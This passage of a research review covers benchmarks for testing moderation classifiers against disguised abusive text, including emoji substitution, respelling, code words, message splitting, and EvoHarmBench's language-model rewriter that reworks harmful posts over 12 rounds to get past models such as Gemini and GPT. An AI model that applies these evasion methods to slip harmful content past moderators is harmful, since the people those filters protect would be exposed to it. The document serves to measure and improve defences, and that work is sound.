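Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues avoided that problem in *Hatemoji* (2021) with HatemojiCheck, a similar test set for emoji. It has 3,930 texts covering seven uses of emoji, such as replacing a threatening verb, the name of a group or a letter inside a word. The researchers sorted 3,295 tweets to learn how people use emoji in abuse, then wrote the test sentences from templates. Three annotators labelled every text, and the researchers replaced 119 that proved ambiguous or unrealistic.

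Perspective caught only 14% of the hateful statements in which an emoji stood for the targeted group, compared with 98% when the same statements used words. Kirk and colleagues also paired the hateful texts with nearly identical harmless ones. Perspective still flagged 80% of the statements in which a friendly emoji replaced a threatening one. Testing only hateful texts would not have revealed that Perspective was reacting to the name of the group and ignoring the emoji.

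### People writing against a model

Hand-written tests don't change as classifiers improve. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) instead had 20 trained annotators write texts to fool a classifier that immediately showed them whether they had succeeded, and retrained the classifier after each round. Four rounds produced the 41,255 texts in the DynaHate collection, on which Twitch's AutoMod later did no better than guessing.

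The share of the annotators' texts that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in the first round to 27.7% in the last, even though the annotators had become more skilled. The classifier's accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% to 95%. Some of that gain may come from the annotators' second-round instructions, which listed many of the weaknesses that HateCheck tests.

In the last two rounds, the annotators based their texts on real hateful posts and found these texts harder to label. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth. More realistic tests may therefore need more annotators per text.

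Error rates from this method also depend on the annotators. A classifier may do much worse against ten fresh annotators than against ten tired ones, so the 27.7% isn't comparable with another team's figure. The annotators also had no accounts to lose and could keep trying for as long as they liked.

### Disguises made by rule

A program with sensible rules can disguise far more texts than a team of annotators can. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) wrote such rules for Korean in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. Korean script groups letters into syllable blocks, which allows disguises that English doesn't. For example, a writer can change one letter inside a block or swap whole blocks. The rules also cover look-alike symbols, foreign scripts, altered spacing and decorative marks.

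Specialists in Korean linguistics derived the rules from disguised text on sites such as Google Maps and Booking.com. Like the Chinese-speaking restaurant customers, the people who wrote that text were presumably hiding complaints from owners, so it is uncertain whether Korean users disguise insults in the same way.

The specialists also checked 7,555 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences and kept 2,294. A program then made three disguised versions of each pair, rejecting changes that failed its automatic checks. The resulting dataset, KOTOX, has about 6,900 pairs. A multilingual classifier trained on the plain sentences had an F1 of 95% on plain text and 54% on disguised text. After training on the disguised sentences, it scored 96% on plain text and 90% on disguised text. But the training and test sentences were disguised using the same rules, so the 90% doesn't show how the classifier would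 handle a disguise it had never seen.

*ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers on kinds of evasion they had not been trained on. Its dataset, DynEscape, has about 38,000 English comments from Jigsaw's public data, altered in nine ways. Some alterations repeat or remove letters, while others add distracting words or an introduction by a supposed expert. A classifier trained on one kind of alteration often did little better than guessing on the others. The researchers' own method, which trains on one kind after another and has a language model interpret each text, averaged 86% accuracy on all nine.

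Perspective averaged 65% and OpenAI's moderation service 63%. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only texts that had already fooled a detector. The researchers checked that 450 altered texts followed the rules, and three students gave a sample an average rating of 0.88 out of 1 for preserving the original meaning.

DynEscape is meant to represent evasion that changes over time, but the researchers chose the order in which the nine alterations appear. They tried four orders, none of which reflects when real users started using each alteration.

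The most realistic starting texts are the 5,002 disguised Chinese posts in *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which come from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. Each had escaped moderation until a user reported it. Two specialists labelled every post and a third checked their work. Seven large language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed an average of 38.4% of the posts when given the platforms' rules. A language model then rewrote the posts over 12 rounds to simulate users who keep trying to evade moderation.

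| Benchmark | Size | Who wrote the texts | Who disguised them | Harmless texts with the same disguise | Retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 3,728 | Researchers | Researchers | No | No |
| HatemojiCheck | 3,930 | Researchers | Researchers | Yes | No |
| DynaHate | 41,255 | Annotators | Annotators | Some | Yes, by people |
| KOTOX | About 6,900 pairs | Taken from an earlier dataset | A program | Yes | No |
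| DynEscape | About 38,000 | Real commenters | A program | Yes | No |
| EvoHarmBench | 5,002 | Real users | Real users, then a language model | No | Yes, by a language model |

All six consist of separate texts, so none can test message splitting.

### Weighting the results by traffic

Suppose a site has tested two classifiers on several kinds of evasion and has to choose one. A plain average would give code words as much influence as ordinary spelling, even if hardly anybody on the site uses them. A traffic-weighted score avoids this:

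R = Σ wₜ × Rₜ

Here t is a type of wording, wₜ is its share of all rule-breaking texts that users send, and Rₜ is the classifier's recall on it. The shares add up to 1, and undisguised text is one of the types.

In this invented example, classifier A is better on plain text and classifier B is better on both kinds of disguise.

| Type of text | Recall of A | Recall of B | Share on the first site | Share on the second site |
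|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.90 | 0.85 | 90% | 60% |
| Misspelled | 0.60 | 0.80 | 8% | 25% |
| Code words | 0.20 | 0.30 | 2% | 15% |

On the first site, A wins by 0.862 to 0.835:

A: 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.60 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.862

B: 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.08 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.835

On the second site, where users disguise far more of their messages, B wins by 0.755 to 0.720:

A: 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.720

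B: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.755

A leads by 0.05 on plain text, while B leads by 0.20 on misspellings and 0.10 on code words. If nobody used code words, B would win once more than 20% of rule-breaking messages were misspelled, because the two leads balance at 20% (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.20 × 0.20). The site therefore doesn't need exact weights to choose between A and B, as long as its rough estimate is clearly above or below 20%.

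The comparison is fair only if both classifiers have the same false positive rate on the site's ordinary messages. Otherwise, B might catch more misspellings because it flags more of everything.

### Why the weights are hard to know

The platform's log of messages that its classifier blocked is a biased source for the weights. It leaves out every successful evasion, so it makes the most effective disguises look rare.

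Suppose the second site already uses classifier A. Out of 1,000 rule-breaking messages, A catches 540 plain ones, 150 misspelled ones and 30 with code words. The log of these 720 blocked messages is 75% plain text, 21% misspellings and 4% code words, although the true share of code words is 15%. With the logged shares as weights, B's lead shrinks from 0.035 to 0.008, and the site might decide that switching isn't worth the trouble.

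User reports fill part of the gap, but people don't report abuse they enjoy or can't decode. The image-sharing platform Pinterest found that reports only weakly track the amount of violating content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*).

A better way is to draw a random sample of everything users try to send, whether or not the filter blocked it. People then read the sample, mark the messages that break a rule and record how each one is disguised. But most messages are harmless. If one in 1,000 breaks a rule, reviewers have to read a million messages to find about 1,000 violations. If 2% of those violations use code words, reviewers will find about 20 that do, and the 95% margin of error on that 2% is nearly one percentage point either way.

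Pinterest reduces the work by sampling risky items more often. An item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and with the risk score that a classifier gives it, and a small constant keeps the chance above zero even for items with very low scores. Dobi and colleagues then correct for the uneven sampling by dividing by each item's chance of selection. The same correction would work for evasion. If pᵢ is the chance of selecting message i, the estimated share of type t is

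wₜ = (sum of 1/pᵢ over sampled violations of type t) ÷ (sum of 1/pᵢ over all sampled violations)

A message that had a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 messages.

This method is less efficient for evasion than for violations in general, because successfully disguised messages get low risk scores. Suppose reviewers read one in 100 high-scoring messages and one in 10,000 of the rest. Each message they find with a code word among the low-scoring ones then represents 10,000 messages, so finding five instead of three would raise the estimate from 30,000 to 50,000. Platforms could get steadier estimates by basing the chance of selection on other signals too, such as user reports or how often the filter has recently blocked the sender.

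Pinterest has a language model label its content samples, which costs less than a tenth as much as human review. Dobi and colleagues compare the model's labels with those of human experts and watch false positives especially closely. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless content, about half of the apparent violations are mistakes. Human reviewers also make mistakes, such as marking a forum's code words harmless because they don't know them. The estimated rate of violations that use code words is therefore probably too low unless some reviewers know the community.

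Pinterest's own figures measure the share of views that go to violating content. A blocked message has no views, so a platform would have to add blocked attempts to such a sample before using it to calculate recall.

Even accurate weights go out of date, partly because users adapt to the classifier. If the second site switches to B, which is much better at catching misspellings, some users may start using code words instead. The site should therefore treat the weighted score as a forecast for the next few weeks or months and repeat the sampling after every major update.

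### Real texts, checked by people

Benchmarks should use texts that real users disguised, because classifiers learn the patterns of whatever produced their training examples. Kang and colleagues tested their method on NoisyHate, which contains misspellings written by people, after training it on DynEscape, which contains text altered by a program. The method did better when they trained it on 20% to 60% of DynEscape than when they used all of it. They think this is because the program's alterations are more extreme than people's.

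Real posts raise privacy problems that invented ones don't. Jian and colleagues masked names, phone numbers and account details, removed all information about who had posted what, and plan to give researchers access only under an agreement.

People also have to confirm that every altered text still breaks the original rule. Many apparent successes in TaeBench's raw attack output failed that test, and automatic checks are a poor substitute for human review. In EvoHarmBench, a language model scored how much of the harmful intent survived each rewrite, and only rewrites above a threshold counted as successes. People judged 84% of a sample of these successes harmful, but they said the same of 77% of the rewrites below the threshold, so the score hardly separated harmful rewrites from harmless ones.

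In the main result, an average of 80.3% of the posts got past the seven large models and passed the automatic check after 12 rounds. If 84% of those were still harmful, the figure would be about 67%, plus any harmful rewrites the check wrongly rejected. Both figures are far above the 38.4% for the posts as users wrote them.

### Harmless texts with the same disguises

A classifier that treats any odd spelling as abuse will score well on a benchmark with no harmless texts, such as NoisyHate. Designers should therefore alter harmless texts in the same way as the abusive ones, and also collect harmless texts that users altered themselves. Users' own alterations may differ from the designers', since somebody who writes "sooo happy" isn't following an attacker's rules.

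Without enough of these texts, retraining can make a classifier worse at recognizing harmless texts, as Vidgen and colleagues found. In their first round, 65% of the new texts were hateful, and the retrained classifier got better at HateCheck's hateful texts but worse at its harmless ones, with an accuracy of 67%. From the second round on, the annotators made half of the new texts by slightly editing the other half to reverse the label. The final classifier scored 93% on the harmless texts and 95% on the hateful ones. The pairs probably helped, though other things also changed between rounds.

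Emoji inside words remained difficult even with such pairs. Kirk and colleagues' classifiers got better at recognising disguised hate, but still struggled with equally disguised harmless statements, such as those expressing a dislike of dogs.

### Conversations and repeated attempts

To cover message splitting, a benchmark needs whole conversations. A test should feed the lines to the classifier in order, with each sender marked, and record when it flags something. The timing matters because flagging a phone number on its second line is useful, but flagging it after the last digit has appeared is too late. The benchmark should also include harmless chats in which people write in fragments.

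A filter that stops most single attempts may still let a persistent user through, so a benchmark could keep each user's attempts together, in order, and report the share of users who get at least one message through within one, three and five tries. Real sequences of attempts are best, but they record how users responded to one particular filter. Another filter might have allowed the first attempt or blocked the one that worked, and there is no record of what the user would have tried next.

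A language model can fill that gap by responding to the classifier under test, as in EvoHarmBench. But EvoHarmBench's simulated user gets more feedback than most real users. It reads the moderator's reasons for each decision, whereas a Roblox player sees only hash marks. It also looks for one rewriting strategy that works for a whole group of similar posts, which is more like an organised campaign than an angry fan. A version that returned only "passed" or "blocked" and allowed only a few attempts would be closer to live chat.

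The success rate also depends heavily on the rewriting model. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jian and colleagues reached a success rate of 73% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the rewriter, 40% with Qwen3-32B and 12% with GPT-5.5, which usually refused or wrote something harmless. Benchmarks that simulate retries should therefore use the same rewriter for every classifier and name it beside the score.

### New data and more languages

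A classifier has to judge messages written after its training, so its test data should be newer than its training data. A random split puts the same disguises in both sets. Splitting by date instead shows how well the classifier handles disguises that became popular after its training ended. HateCheck has been public since 2020, so its texts may well be in the newest models' training data. Designers could keep part of each new collection private and replace that part regularly.

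Benchmarks should also split training and test data by author. When Vidgen and colleagues tested their classifier on texts by annotators who hadn't contributed to its training data, its performance dropped substantially. Some of its apparent skill had come from learning how particular people write.

A platform that notices a new disguise early may need only a modest number of labelled examples to train its classifier to detect it. One round of about 2,000 emoji texts raised the F1 of Kirk and colleagues' classifier from 0.49 to 0.77 on their emoji test sets, and two further rounds did not improve it.

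Other languages need more than a translated English benchmark, because their writing systems allow different disguises. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages and has separate spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 texts, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The multilingual classifier in KOTOX did very well on plain Korean but badly on disguised Korean. An average over languages could hide such a gap, so benchmarks should report each language separately.

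### A separate worst-case score

A serious weakness may barely affect the traffic-weighted score if few people currently exploit it. On the first site, A's recall on code words is only 0.20, but code words make up 2% of violations, so perfect recall on them would raise A's score by just 0.016. If users learn that code words work, the share of violations that use them could rise within days, as it did on Twitter in 2016.

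The simplest worst-case score is the lowest recall on any type, which is 0.20 for A and 0.30 for B. It is unaffected by the weights but still depends on how the designers define the types. A broad type such as "misspelled" could hide one kind of misspelling that nearly always evades the classifier.

A more demanding test lets an algorithm search for the most damaging rewrite of each text, with people checking the results. The benchmark should state how many attempts the algorithm gets and whether it receives scores, reasons or only decisions. Jian and colleagues also measured how often rewrites designed to evade one model also evaded another. Between 49% and 55% evaded the second model and kept their intent, compared with 72% to 77% for the first. An attacker can therefore prepare rewrites on a model that anybody can query and have a good chance of evading another.

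Combining the weighted and worst-case scores into one number could hide a poor worst-case result. A small forum whose users rarely disguise anything may reasonably choose a classifier by its weighted score. A large platform that attracts organised campaigns should give more weight to the worst-case score.

### What European and British rules ask for

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish reports on how they moderate content. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out standard forms for these reports. Companies must describe their automated moderation, its precise purposes and any safeguards. The regulation has a separate section for indicators of accuracy.

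Very large platforms and search engines publish transparency reports twice a year and other services once a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission harmonises transparency reporting rules under Digital Services Act*. Companies had to start collecting data for the standard forms on 1 July 2025, with the first reports due in early 2026, according to the Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

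The Commission's descriptions of these duties don't mention disguised text or recall by type of evasion. A general accuracy figure can't replace either. For example, if a platform measures accuracy by how many automated removals it later reverses, the figure reflects wrongful removals but not posts that evaded removal, so the platform could report an excellent result while missing every code word.

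Ofcom's recent detection measures in Britain mainly cover images. Its *Statement* (2026) of 18 May recommends that certain services use hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known images, to find intimate pictures shared without consent. Its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends technology for detecting image-based child abuse material. Neither recommendation would test whether a classifier recognises a respelled insult.

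In May 2026, Ofcom also sent the government its final advice on minimum standards of accuracy for technology that it could require a service to use. A minister must approve the standards before anyone can accredit a technology under them. Ofcom's outline of the process doesn't mention evasive text, although an accuracy standard for text classifiers would be a natural place to cover it.

Companies don't have to follow the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice. The UK Government says they may use an alternative if they can show that it is equally effective. For a text classifier, that evidence should include recall on disguised messages from a random sample, the number of messages used to calculate each figure, and the false positive rate on harmless messages with the same disguises.
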